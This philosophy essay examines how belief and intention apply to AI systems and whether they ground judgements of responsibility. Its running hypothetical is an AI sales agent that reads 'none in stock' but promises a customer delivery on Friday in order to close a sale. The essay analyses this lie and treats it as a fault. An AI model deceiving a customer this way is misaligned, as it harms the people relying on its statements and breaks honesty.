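# Mental-State Attribution to AI Systems and the Normative Role of Belief and Intention

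## Belief, intention and agency: explaining behaviour and judging it

People ascribe mental states to one another, to animals and, increasingly, to computer programs. To ascribe a state is to say or judge that someone or something has it, for example that a colleague believes the meeting is at ten, that a cat intends to catch a mouse, or that a chatbot thinks its user lives in Leeds. These ascriptions help to explain and predict behaviour. They also inform judgements about it, such as whether a false statement was a lie or whether someone deserves blame. Philosophers have long disputed how these two uses relate and whether one matters more. The dispute now has practical consequences because companies deploy AI agents. These systems, usually built on a language model (a program trained to continue text), pursue a task over many steps using tools such as databases and email. The industry calls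 them "agents", but this leaves open whether they are agents in the philosopher's sense, beings that act.

### A false promise about a spare part

In a hypothetical case, a firm that sells machine parts uses an AI agent to answer its customers. A customer asks about a pump seal, and the agent replies that the seal is in stock and will arrive on Friday. The firm has no seals, so nothing arrives, and the customer's machine stands idle all weekend. The reply could have come about in at least four ways.

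| How the false reply came about | What the agent took to be true | What the agent was trying to do | What people would call it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent drafted "out of stock", and a software fault garbled the message | There are no seals | Report the shortage | A malfunction |
| The agent read the stock record, which was out of date and still listed three seals | There are seals | Inform the customer | A mistake |
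| The agent never checked the record and assumed that the firm had seals | There are seals | Inform the customer | Carelessness |
| The agent read "none in stock" and wrote Friday anyway | There are no seals | Close the sale | A lie |

The customer reads the same words and loses the same weekend in every case. The verdict changes mostly because of what the agent believed or intended. The agent behind the garbled message and the agent that lied both believed the shelf was empty, but the first intended to report the shortage and the second intended to hide it. The lie differs from the honest mistake in what the agent believed about the seals. The honest mistake and the carelessness have the same belief and intention, shown in the middle two columns of the table, but differ in whether the agent met a standard of checking. It met the standard when it read the outdated record and failed it when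 it read nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* includes the same kind of standard in responsibility for outcomes, requiring that the person was aware of the likely consequences, or at least could and should have been.

The table uses mental verbs that a sceptic would refuse to apply to software. Nobody would object to them if a human clerk were at the keyboard, and the four verdicts would be the same. It is harder to say how much of this applies to the machine.

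The verdicts also affect how people respond. P. F. Strawson, in a 1962 essay that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the source of much current work on responsibility, observed that people respond very differently to an injury done by accident than to the same injury done out of contempt. A customer who learns of the outdated record will want the firm to fix its records. If she learns of the lie, she will probably also stop trusting anything else the agent tells her.

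### Belief, desire and intention

A belief is a state of taking something to be true. In the university lecture slides *AI and Mental States*, Vogt (2025) adds the standard points that belief is an attitude to a proposition, such as "there are seals in stock", and that the proposition may be false, which separates belief from knowledge. Someone who forms a belief also aims to hold true what really is true, so a false belief fails by its own standard.

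A desire is a state of wanting something to be the case. An intention is a state of being settled on doing something, and it guides planning and action. A person can easily want something without intending to do it. For example, a clerk may want both to close a sale and to be straight with the customer when she can't do both. Once she settles on closing the sale, she has an intention and begins to arrange other things around it, wording the email carefully and keeping the customer from ringing the warehouse.

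Philosophers often contrast belief with desire and intention by their "direction of fit". The idea owes most to a story by Elizabeth Anscombe, which *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) retells. A man goes shopping with a list, while a detective tries to write down what he buys. If both lists say butter but the man buys margarine, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought and the detective's is in what he wrote. Beliefs are like the detective's list because they are supposed to match the world, while desires and intentions are like the shopper's because the world is supposed to come to match them. A firm's statement that a parcel "will arrive on Friday" can have either direction of fit. If no parcel arrives, the statement was wrong if it was a forecast, but if it was a promise, the firm is at fault for failing to send the parcel.

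Direction of fit does not distinguish intention from desire. Suppose a rival firm happens to deliver a seal to the customer on Friday. If the clerk wanted the customer to have one, she now has what she wanted, but if she intended to send one herself, she has not done what she intended. Some critics, including Sobel and Copp, also deny that the metaphor explains what belief and desire are. Even in the story, the word "mistake" assumes a standard of correctness, so the contrast is not a neutral description of two kinds of state.

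Intention has proved the hardest of the three to classify. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson (2001) describes changing his mind about it. In 1963 he held that "the intention with which" someone acts does not refer to a state and merely redescribes the action in terms of its reasons. He later considered intending itself, including cases where someone intends to do something but has not yet begun, and came to regard it as the basic notion on which the others depend.

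### Two pictures of agency

Davidson holds that a person acts for a reason when a belief and a desire cause the action. The desire can be any "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind, from a sense of duty to a passing whim, and the belief is that the action is of that kind. His example is a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action, and the man's wish to turn on the light explains it under the description "flipping the switch" but not under "alerting the prowler". Davidson's main argument for the causal view is that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet not perform it for that reason. For example, a clerk may be honest and also know that her manager listens to the calls. Both give her a reason to tell a customer the truth, but she may have told it only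 because of the manager. Davidson thinks that only causation can account for this "because". Many of his contemporaries thought reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, the 1963 essay that makes his argument, *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, did much to reverse that consensus, and the causal view became dominant.

Christine Korsgaard (2014), in *The Normative Constitution of Agency*, adds to this causal conception a normative one, in which a person makes herself an agent by following principles. Korsgaard (2009), in *The Activity of Reason*, defines a reason as a ground of belief or action that the person who believes or acts has endorsed. A person must therefore follow a rational requirement, taking it as an instruction, and not merely conform to it. A clerk whose screen fills in the correct stock figure conforms to the norm of honesty every time, but she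 follows it only if she gives the correct figure because she sees that she ought to. Korsgaard (2008), in *Acting for a reason*, holds that motivation itself must include an awareness that responding in this way is appropriate. She also keeps the causal picture, since a creature with many impulses must unify itself so that it, and not merely some impulse in it, can count as the cause of its movements. On her account, it does so by conforming to the laws of reason.

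For the agent that read "none in stock" and wrote Friday, Davidson's account requires that a desire to close the sale, together with a belief that this message would close it, caused the message. Korsgaard's also requires that the agent took closing the sale to count in favour of sending it. Which machines a theory counts as agents depends largely on how demanding it is on such points. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argued that Davidson's standard excluded every AI system of the time, while a minimal standard, on which a system need only regulate its interactions with its environment by its own goals, included all of them and living cells too. Several writers have since assessed agency along several dimensions instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, scores systems on five: goal-directedness,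 autonomy, the power to affect the world directly, planning, and acting for reasons. He treats a system as acting for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, list seven capacities. They grant a robotic vacuum cleaner some claim to agency because it has a few of these, and place "self-regulation in light of norms" among the further capacities of more sophisticated agents. A sales agent could therefore score well on planning and goal-directedness without taking its goal to count in favour of its actions, as Korsgaard requires.

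### Explaining with a mental state and judging by it

The explanatory role of a mental state is what it contributes to causing, predicting or explaining behaviour. If the customer writes back and offers to collect the seal that evening, an agent with the outdated record will invite her over. An agent that has read "none in stock" and wants to keep the sale will try to delay her visit. Attributing a belief to the agent therefore helps us predict its reply. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires, relies on this role.

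A mental state's normative role is what it contributes to evaluating, justifying, blaming or excusing behaviour, or to demanding reasons for it. Suppose a seller falsely tells a customer that an item is in stock. If the seller believed the shelf was empty, they can't use the excuse "I didn't know". If they also aimed to close the sale, the false statement was a lie, and the customer has grounds to demand an explanation.

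A single remark often both explains an action and offers a justification for it. In Davidson's example, "You stepped on my toes" explains why I stepped on yours and is meant to justify it. Davidson held that a reason's power to justify depends on its power to explain, but not the reverse. My belief that you stepped on my toes explains what I did even if you never touched me. This limits any view that treats the normative role as primary. If the aim of closing the sale had no part in producing the message, then the accusation that the agent wrote Friday in order to close the sale is false, even if it would be useful to have someone to accuse.

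Vogt notes that some philosophers want to ascribe representations to AI systems partly to separate the builders' responsibility for the overall design from the responsibility the system might have for a particular output that nobody could predict. She replies that we cannot assign responsibility to something just because we need someone to blame. Perhaps the system caused the output and no one is responsible for it.

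Talk of the normative role can cover three claims that are easy to run together:

- (a) To have a belief or an intention is to have a normative standing.
- (b) Beliefs and intentions may be ordinary facts, but they matter mainly for their normative role.
- (c) To ascribe a belief or an intention is itself to hold someone to something.

Under claim (a), a belief is something like a debt. Owing someone fifty pounds consists only in being obliged to pay and open to complaint for not paying, so no scan of the debtor would find the debt. Robert Brandom and Akeel Bilgrami, who treat beliefs or intentions as commitments, defend versions of (a). Under claim (b), a belief is more like a driver's blood alcohol level, a chemical fact that a laboratory can measure without any view on how people ought to drive, though most of the interest in it comes from drink-driving law. Claim (c) concerns what speakers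 do. Someone who tells a driver in front of a police officer that he is drunk is accusing him, whatever drunkenness consists in.

The drunk driver shows that (b) and (c) can hold where (a) does not, since his condition is entirely chemical. One can also accept (a) and deny (c). A historian who records that a medieval abbey owed money to a wool merchant ascribes a normative standing without holding anyone to anything. So an argument for one of these claims is not by itself an argument for another, and they need different evidence. Claim (a) concerns what beliefs and intentions are, and depends on the philosophical case for treating them as commitments. Because (b) includes the word "mainly", supporting it requires comparing what we would lose without the normative role with what we would lose without the explanatory one. Observations of how people talk are directly relevant to (c).

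The claims also have different implications for the sales agent. If (a) is true, we have to ask whether software can be under a commitment at all. If (b) is true and (a) is false, engineers might establish that the agent had registered the empty shelf, much as a laboratory establishes a blood alcohol level, but it would still be an open question whether any norm applies to the agent as a result. If (c) is true, a manager who writes in a report that the agent "knew there were none left" has already begun to treat it as answerable for what it did, even if he doesn't mean to.

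### Three senses of responsibility

Judging someone by her beliefs and intentions can mean more than one thing. David Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that a full theory of moral responsibility needs three conceptions of it. His examples all involve people in domestic life.

An act or attitude is attributable to an agent when it expresses what the agent is like or cares about. A serial killer's mother may still care for her son even though she judges him a worthless human being. Shoemaker thinks that asking her to justify her care is pointless because it is not based on reasons, but that it still shows who she is.

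A person is answerable for an action when others can rightly ask him for his reasons. Every year Martha drops hints about what she would like for their anniversary, and every year her husband George gives her carnations, the flowers she likes least. She can rightly ask him what he was thinking. She is disappointed in him but does not want to punish him.

When a person is accountable for something, others can also rightly blame him, impose a sanction or make him repair the damage. For example, in another version of the marriage, Martha finds proof that George has been having several affairs and swings a golf club at him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gary Watson, who had earlier distinguished accountability from attributability, pointed out that accountability raises questions of fairness because it exposes people to adverse treatment. Someone whose upbringing made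 it overwhelmingly hard to learn to respect a moral standard may have a claim to gentler blame for violating it, even though his conduct plainly shows what he values.

Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker with the same main title, holds that only answerability is real. She argues that the killer's mother does have reasons to care about him, which lie in their shared history; a woman who had given him up at birth would presumably feel no such care. Smith admits that she cannot prove this. Her point about obsessive-compulsive disorder is stronger. The disorder explains much of what a sufferer does and feels, as attributability seems to require, yet hardly anyone holds the sufferer responsible for it. In the marriage example, she imagines Martha losing patience and telling George, with open resentment, that she doesn't like carnations.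 George has done nothing different, so Martha's outburst cannot have moved him from one kind of responsibility to another. This is a good objection to defining accountability by the reaction it draws, but a weaker one to defining it by the kind of norm George broke, and Smith notes that Shoemaker uses both definitions.

All three senses of responsibility apply to a human clerk who lies about the seals. Her lie shows how little she cares about the customer, the customer may ask her why she lied, and the firm may discipline her. On Shoemaker's view, an AI agent that could not give or weigh reasons might still be responsible in the attributability sense, provided its conduct expressed something it cared about. On Smith's view, it would not be morally responsible in any sense.

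## Beliefs and intentions as explanations of behaviour

Many philosophers hold that a state counts as a belief or an intention because of what it explains, but they disagree about what provides the explanation. Dennett points to a pattern in behaviour, Eric Schwitzgebel to behaviour and conscious experience, and representationalists to a state inside the system that carries the content and causes the action. These accounts can lead to different conclusions about the agent that read "none in stock" and promised the customer her seal by Friday.

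### The intentional stance and real patterns

Taking the intentional stance towards something means treating it as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to desire given its purpose, then predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. On Dennett's account, a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably explains and predicts its behaviour. This view, a form of interpretationism, sets no separate condition on what is inside the system.

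On this view, an interpreter has to attribute beliefs and desires together, because each is defined in terms of the other. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), quote Robert Stalnaker's definition. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it, along with one's other beliefs, were true. The Friday message makes sense if the agent believes there are seals and wants to inform the customer, but also if it believes there are none and wants the sale. The rest of the agent's behaviour can help to decide between these interpretations. If it urgently orders seals while telling customers that the shelf is full, the second interpretation explains more of what it does.

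One worry is that beliefs, understood this way, are only useful fictions. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares them to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody could find by cutting an object open, yet physicists take it seriously because it helps them represent real forces. He contrasts it with "Dennett's lost sock center", a point defined by the positions of all the socks he has ever lost, which is equally well defined but useless.

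Dennett's test for a real pattern comes from information theory. He presents six frames of 900 dots, all printed by one program that alternates ten black dots with ten white ones to make five black bars. Each frame has a different amount of random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. A nearly clean frame needs far fewer, because the sender can give the rule and list the exceptions. The noisiest frame has so many exceptions that using the rule saves nothing. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot record, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

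A firm could apply a similar test to a thousand of its agent's conversations. The full transcript corresponds to the dot-by-dot record, and the shorter description might be "it believes what the stock record says and wants to close sales", plus a list of exceptions. If this description captures what the agent told customers, what it reordered and whom it put off, there is a real pattern in the log, but it may not be a pattern of belief. If the agent promises Friday delivery to everyone, "it always says Friday" is an even shorter description and doesn't refer to any mental state. Attributing beliefs to the agent is useful only where its behaviour varies with the stock record in ways that no such simple rule captures.

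Dennett calls his position mild realism. It lies between Fodor's view that beliefs are structures in the brain and Richard Rorty's view that the pattern in behaviour exists only in the mind of the observer. Dennett accepts that people also ascribe beliefs to empathise with others and organise their memories, but holds that both uses depend on people being able to predict one another.

### Superficialism

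In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel argues that whether someone believes something depends entirely on "superficial" facts, which are fairly easy to observe, and not on deep facts about the brain or underlying architecture. Interpretationism is one form of superficialism, since it holds that belief depends only on behaviour and environment. On this view, a being made of solid balsa wood would have whatever beliefs fitted its behaviour, if it could behave at all.

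Schwitzgebel's own version, liberal dispositionalism, counts more than behaviour as part of the surface. On this view, to believe something is to have a certain pattern of dispositions, which may be to behave in certain ways, to have conscious experiences, or to enter other cognitive states, such as drawing a conclusion. In his example, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them and to think less of a friend's taste for wearing them. He compares this to being an extravert, which consists in having an outgoing pattern of dispositions, whatever brain mechanism produces it.

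These dispositions hold only when other things are equal. A woman who finds dungarees hideous might wear a pair to put off an unwanted suitor, and her choice would be part of the pattern of believing them hideous. Likewise, the lying sales agent's Friday message does not count against its believing that the shelf is empty if the aim of closing the sale explains the message. The agent should still be disposed to reorder seals and to give the true figure to an auditor who isn't buying anything.

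Schwitzgebel thinks that belief also involves having the right experiences, so an entity with no consciousness could at best be an in-between case, matching an important part of the pattern for belief but departing sharply from the rest. He includes experience for a practical reason. We care what people believe because we care how they would act, what they would feel and what they would infer. This supports including experience in the case of a friend, but less clearly in the case of a sales agent, whose customers mainly need to know what it will do. Schwitzgebel has no strong objection to a purely behavioural version defended on practical grounds.

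### Representationalism

According to representationalists such as Jerry Fodor, a system believes that there are no seals only if it has an internal state that represents there being no seals and plays the causal role of a belief, combining with its desires to produce action. It intends to close the sale only if it has a state that represents closing the sale and steers its messages towards it. Fodor also required thoughts to have parts that a thinker can recombine. A clerk who can think that the seals are in the warehouse and the filters are in the van can also think that the filters are in the warehouse and the seals are in the van.

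On a representationalist view, the sales agent believes there are none in stock only if it formed a state with that content, rather than just receiving the words "none in stock" as input, and that state helped produce its reply, perhaps by leading it to avoid giving a tracking number. Suppose a second agent sends exactly the same messages in every possible conversation by looking up ready-made replies in a vast table. A representationalist can ascribe the belief to the first agent and deny it to the second, while a theory that counts only behaviour has to treat them alike.

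Representationalists can point out that people say someone acted *because* she believed something, which seems to name an inner cause. Schwitzgebel replies that a glass also breaks because it is fragile, and fragility is a disposition. The word "because" therefore does not settle whether beliefs are inner causes. A clerk who has two reasons to tell the truth but acts on only one is a harder case for him, because she has the dispositions associated with both reasons. A representationalist can ask which state produced her answer.

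Some representationalists build more of human psychology into their accounts of belief. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, cites an account by Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum in which contrary evidence makes a believer uncomfortable and beliefs grow stronger if left alone. Language models are unlikely to have beliefs in this sense. Schwitzgebel objects that such accounts describe how belief works in one kind of animal, and so exclude aliens and machines on the basis of their architecture alone.

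### Representations and dispositions in language models

Goldstein and Levinstein apply both interpretationism and representationalism to language models. They argue from research on models' internals that these systems have robust internal representations. The models meet five conditions drawn from different theories, such as carrying information about the world and having internal states that affect the output. But they leave open whether models also have the stable dispositions to act that belief and desire require.

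Goldstein and Levinstein's best evidence for such dispositions comes from coding agents, which break a task into parts, write and test code, and change course when a plan fails. It is natural to describe such an agent as having beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification and an intention to carry out its current plan. However, the user sets the agent's goals, and Goldstein and Levinstein say current agents start each session with no lasting memory. They also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that alignment training (the further training that makes a model behave as its developers want) produces shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt.

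Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability in a model's answers as potentially the most serious problem. If a sales agent says that seals have run out when a customer asks politely, but that they are plentiful when the question contains a typing error, an interpreter can't easily assign it any belief about seals. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Alternatively, one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation, in which case inconsistent answers would be evidence of lying. The second reply needs independent support, because if every change of answer can count as a lie, no behaviour could show that the model lacks a belief.

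They think representationalists have the easier task, because researchers can inspect every internal state of a model, which they can't do with a brain. But even for representationalists, it would be doubtful whether an internal state counts as a belief if it guided behaviour under one wording and not under another.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) considers cases in which a model appears to refer to something in a new way, and argues that beliefs, desires and intentions explain these cases more easily than details of the model's workings do. According to interpretationism, this explanatory success is direct evidence that the model has those states. Anyone who accepts the paper's argument and gives interpretationism some chance of being true should therefore become somewhat more confident that language models have beliefs. The size of the increase depends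 on how likely she already thought interpretationism was.

### Mindless machines and the debunking arguments

Shevlin groups views about AI minds by two questions: whether current systems have mental states, and whether it is appropriate for users to ascribe such states to them. Supporters of the "mindless machines" view answer no to both. They often argue that a language model only predicts the next piece of text by multiplying matrices, so there is nothing left for beliefs to explain.

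Shevlin replies with the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation. One can explain how people detect temperature by saying what the capacity is for, describing how the body compares signals from warm and cold sensors, or tracing the nerves involved. None of these explanations replaces the others. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), including Shevlin, derive two requirements from this point. A debunking explanation must be incompatible with the mental one, and it must be better. They doubt that matrix multiplication meets either requirement. It accounts for every output, so it does not help predict a particular one. By contrast, the hypothesis that the sales agent has registered the empty shelf lets us predict, for example, that it will reorder.

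Grzankowski and colleagues accept that facts about a model's training sometimes undercut the case for attributing mental states to it. For example, models learn from text full of people's reports of their experiences, which plausibly explains why a model would report experiences even if it had none. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text expresses no communicative intent because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues respond that a model might learn to represent its readers while learning to predict text, and that cognitive scientists don't yet know what kind of history a system needs in order to understand.

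The other debunking strategy in their paper uses failures as evidence against a capacity. If a model had the capacity, it should succeed on every task for which that capacity is enough, so a failure should lower confidence that it has it. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a failure may have another cause. For example, models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks rather than letter by letter. People make systematic errors too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, they readily say two, although Noah built the Ark, and no one concludes from this that they cannot reason.

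These replies work well against isolated failures, but less well against the instability that worries Goldstein and Levinstein. If that instability were widespread, there would be few steady dispositions for beliefs to explain. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a catastrophic pattern of errors could be strong evidence against a capacity, and claim only that neither strategy is decisive.

Their own position, "modest inflationism", treats people's readiness to ascribe mental states to language models as some evidence in favour of doing so, though other evidence can defeat it. This readiness carries most weight for "metaphysically undemanding" states such as belief, and much less for consciousness. A state that met Fodor's condition would be an F-belief, their term for a lean but real kind of mental state, even if human belief involves more. Shevlin observes in his own paper that developers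 deliberately design systems to seem humanlike, so users' readiness to ascribe minds to them partly reflects the design, which is a reason to discount part of this evidence.

### Role-play and minimal agents

Another approach keeps the mental vocabulary but treats it like talk about fictional characters. Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a chatbot is best seen as playing a role. Shevlin develops this into a stronger "mere roleplay" view, which denies that models have mental states but allows users to speak as if they did.

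The view explains some strange behaviour well. In a 2025 exercise by the AI company Anthropic, its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small vending business in the company's offices. The model announced that it would deliver goods to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It had no body, so an ordinary intention to deliver the goods cannot explain the announcement, which is easier to understand as something said in the role of a shopkeeper.

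Shevlin's main objection is that role-play normally requires an actor. We can predict what a character in a play will do because a writer or performer with real intentions controls the character. If a language model has no mental states of its own, the success of the role-play strategy needs some other explanation. A defender could answer that human authors supplied the patterns during training. Shevlin thinks this answer fits early models, which drifted between voices, better than current assistants, which search the web, take in new information and keep to a goal. An AI sales agent might be continuing a story about a dishonest salesman, but it would still have to keep track of a real stock record and a real customer to continue it.

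Shevlin therefore finds some appeal in a third view, on which language models are "minimal cognitive agents" with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. Belief is a relatively "shallow" concept, meaning that whether it applies to a system depends little on how the system works inside, unlike a "deep" concept such as nausea, which involves particular bodily functions. Shevlin also suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including sensitivity to evidence and range of inference. A chess computer has something like beliefs about the board, but they play no part outside the game, while a language model's belief-like states cover most of what people write about. Shevlin sets aside consciousness and the question of what gives a state its content, so anyone who thinks belief depends on either can accept the rest of his argument and still deny that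 models believe anything.

A system's contact with the world also matters. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, compared talk of a model's beliefs to saying that a phone "thinks we're in the car park", which misleads nobody, but he warned that models' humanlike behaviour made it very tempting to go further. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, adds that a simple chatbot cannot go and see whether a pot is full of water, and that the word "belief" needs less caution as systems gain ways of finding out. The sales agent has only some of this ability, because it can look up the stock record but cannot check the shelf itself.

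### Quasi-belief and belief*

Engineers and customers often need to discuss what a system will do without first resolving these disputes. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, offers the term "quasi-belief" for this purpose. A system has a quasi-belief that the shelf is empty if its behaviour is interpretable, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes the shelf is empty. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers only stipulates the meaning of a new word. He thinks current models behave consistently enough to have many quasi-beliefs, but not on subjects where their answers vary too much.

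Schwitzgebel's term is "belief*", which means belief without any commitment to consciousness. A language model has a belief* that P if:

- it consistently outputs P, or something equivalent, when someone asks directly;
- it often outputs P when P is relevant to something else that it is writing;
- it rarely denies P or what plainly follows from it, and rarely writes as if it did not know;
- when P and its other beliefs* plainly imply something that matters to its next output, it commonly states that conclusion or enters a state that makes stating it later easier;
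- these dispositions stay fairly stable unless it meets new evidence against P.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not meet these conditions in general. For example, when asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered iron and then, in the same reply, cobalt. But he thought models probably did have beliefs* about widely known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Newer models have since replaced the ones he tested, so the conditions are of more lasting interest than his verdict.

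Read literally, the conditions give the wrong result for a liar. The agent that read "none in stock" and wrote Friday does not tell the customer the truth when asked, so it fails the first condition and probably the third. Yet it can only be lying if it believes the shelf is empty. Schwitzgebel says that the list could be refined, and his allowance for other things being equal suggests that the observer should give most weight to what the agent does when it has nothing to gain by misleading anyone, such as when it reorders parts.

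Schwitzgebel uses the asterisk mainly to leave out consciousness, whereas Chalmers uses "quasi-" to leave open whatever else genuine belief may require. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, could equally be said to quasi-desire to know more about the people who typed to it, although it seems to differ from a language model in more than degree. Whether the objection succeeds depends largely on what makes a scheme of interpretation appropriate. Dennett's test could exclude ELIZA, since a few rules for turning statements into questions describe its output better than any desire does. Congdon also thinks that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs, but a manager can forecast what the agent will tell the next customer without deciding this.

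### Rationality as an ideal and as a standard

All these accounts assume that a believer is at least somewhat rational. Someone who takes the intentional stance starts by treating the target as rational, and Stalnaker defines belief for "a potentially rational agent". Schwitzgebel's conditions refer to what plainly follows from a belief. Fodor's theory requires reasoning that follows familiar patterns. On any of these accounts, an agent that read "none in stock" and never drew any conclusion from it would hardly count as believing it.

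The assumption that an agent is rational could be an idealisation, like the frictionless surfaces of physics. If an agent tells one customer that seals have run out and another, a minute later, that there are plenty, an observer who is only predicting its behaviour has made a bad forecast, and must either change the beliefs she ascribes or record an exception. She need not think the agent has done anything wrong, just as a white dot where the rule calls for a black one in Dennett's frames is only noise. Too much noise destroys the pattern, so an interpreter can find beliefs only in a system that is fairly rational. Rationality is therefore a condition of having beliefs, but it does not yet follow that the system ought to be more rational than it is.

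Rationality could also be a standard that the agent can fail to meet. Dennett mentions that people sometimes want to remove noise instead of ignoring it, as a copy editor does when he treats a misspelling as the writer's mistake and corrects it. The observer who revises her forecast is like the detective in Anscombe's story of the shopping list, who has to correct his own list. The editor is like someone who holds the shopper to the shopping list.

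Predictable errors show why the difference matters. A psychologist who knows about the Moses question will predict the irrational answer, "two", but that answer is still a mistake. Similarly, if the sales agent contradicted itself whenever its monthly sales target fell due, an engineer could learn to predict the contradictions, but the firm would still have reason to call them faults. Dennett, Schwitzgebel and the representationalists can use rationality to work out what an agent believes without holding the agent to it as a standard. But an ascription's predictive success does not explain why a contradiction is a fault in the agent as well as a difficulty for whoever is predicting its behaviour. That standard must come either from what belief is or from the practices of the people who ascribe it.

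## Beliefs and intentions as commitments

Philosophers who accept claim (a), that having a belief or an intention means having a normative standing, can explain why an agent that contradicts itself is at fault. In their view, anyone who believes there are seals in stock is committed to whatever follows from that belief and can be criticized for failing to keep to it.

The view owes much to a passage in Wilfrid Sellars's *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). Sellars held that when we call a state knowledge, we are "placing it in the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describing it empirically. If a clerk claims to know that a seal is there, a customer can ask her how she knows. Nobody asks a barcode scanner for its grounds, even if it beeps reliably whenever a seal passes under it.

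Sellars's sentence concerns knowledge, and few people would deny that calling something knowledge evaluates it. Belief is a harder case, since people believe many things they cannot justify. Robert Brandom extends the idea to belief by distinguishing commitment to a claim from entitlement to it. On his account, an unjustified belief still belongs in the space of reasons, as a commitment the believer is not entitled to.

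### How scorekeeping works

Brandom's *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality* starts from an imaginary game in which each player has a list of sentences. Players assert a sentence by adding it to their list, which is their score. These moves count as assertions only if adding one sentence can oblige a player to add others. Someone who asserts that a swatch of cloth is red ought also to accept that it is coloured. She may fail to do so and still remain in the game, because the rule concerns what she ought to accept rather than what she will accept.

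Brandom grants that a few beliefs might have no consequences, but thinks that if nothing ever followed from any item on a list, the items would not be beliefs. So a parrot that squawks "The swatch is red" has not asserted anything, because it does not grasp what it would be committing itself to.

The players also have to distinguish the commitments a speaker is entitled to from those she is not. When they ask her for a reason, they are asking what entitles her to her claim, and she answers by making another claim that supports it. Anyone who makes an assertion therefore accepts that others may, at least in some circumstances, demand her reasons.

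Two claims are incompatible when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. The agent that gives two customers opposite answers about the seals is therefore at fault, because it is committed to both claims and entitled to neither.

Commitment, entitlement and incompatibility give Brandom three ways in which one claim can follow from another:

- Commitment passes from "there are three seals on the shelf" to "there are seals on the shelf", so anyone who accepts the first must accept the second.
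- Entitlement passes from "the record lists three seals" to "there are three seals on the shelf". The record is a good reason for the second claim, but someone who accepts what the record lists may still doubt it.
- "The swatch is vermilion" entails "the swatch is red" because everything incompatible with its being red is also incompatible with its being vermilion.

Being committed to what follows from a belief is not quite the same as being obliged to believe it, a distinction that *Propositional Attitudes as Commitments* also draws. If a clerk believes that every order placed today will arrive on Friday, she is committed to thinking that a pump seal ordered today will arrive on Friday. But when she learns that the seal is out of stock, she ought to give up the general belief rather than accept its consequence.

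### A score for "it will arrive on Friday"

Suppose the sales agent has read "none in stock" but tells the customer that the seal is in stock and will arrive on Friday. She takes its word. In the second turn, she says that the firm's website lists the seal as unavailable and asks how the agent knows. It replies that the warehouse record lists three. In the third, she offers to collect one that evening. The agent then withdraws its claims and tells her that there are no seals and that the next delivery to the warehouse is on Tuesday.

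The customer and a manager who has the agent's log would score the conversation as follows.

| Turn | What the agent is committed to | What this rules out | Entitlement in the customer's score | Entitlement in the manager's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A seal is in stock and will arrive on Friday | The shelf is empty | Entitled by default | Not entitled, because the agent had read "none in stock" |
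| 2 | The same, and the record lists three seals | The shelf is empty, or the record lists none | In doubt after her question, restored by the answer | Not entitled to the original claims or to the new one |
| 3 | No seals are in stock, and the next delivery is on Tuesday | The firm has a seal to send for Friday | Entitled, though she trusts it less | Entitled, because the record supports it |

*On the Asymmetry between Practical and Doxastic Discursive Commitments* (2014), a blog post on Brandom's work, describes a "default and challenge structure of entitlement", in which people normally treat a speaker as entitled to a claim until they have some reason to question it. The customer's first entry reflects this structure, and the website gave her a reason to question the claim.

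According to Brandom, to assert a claim is to present it as fit for use as a premise. After the first turn, the customer may have told her foreman that the machine would run on Saturday. If he asks why, she can refer him to the agent, which became responsible for defending its claim by making it. The agent is no longer committed to the claim after withdrawing it in the third turn, but the withdrawal does not undo the foreman's plans or the customer's right to ask why the agent mentioned three seals.

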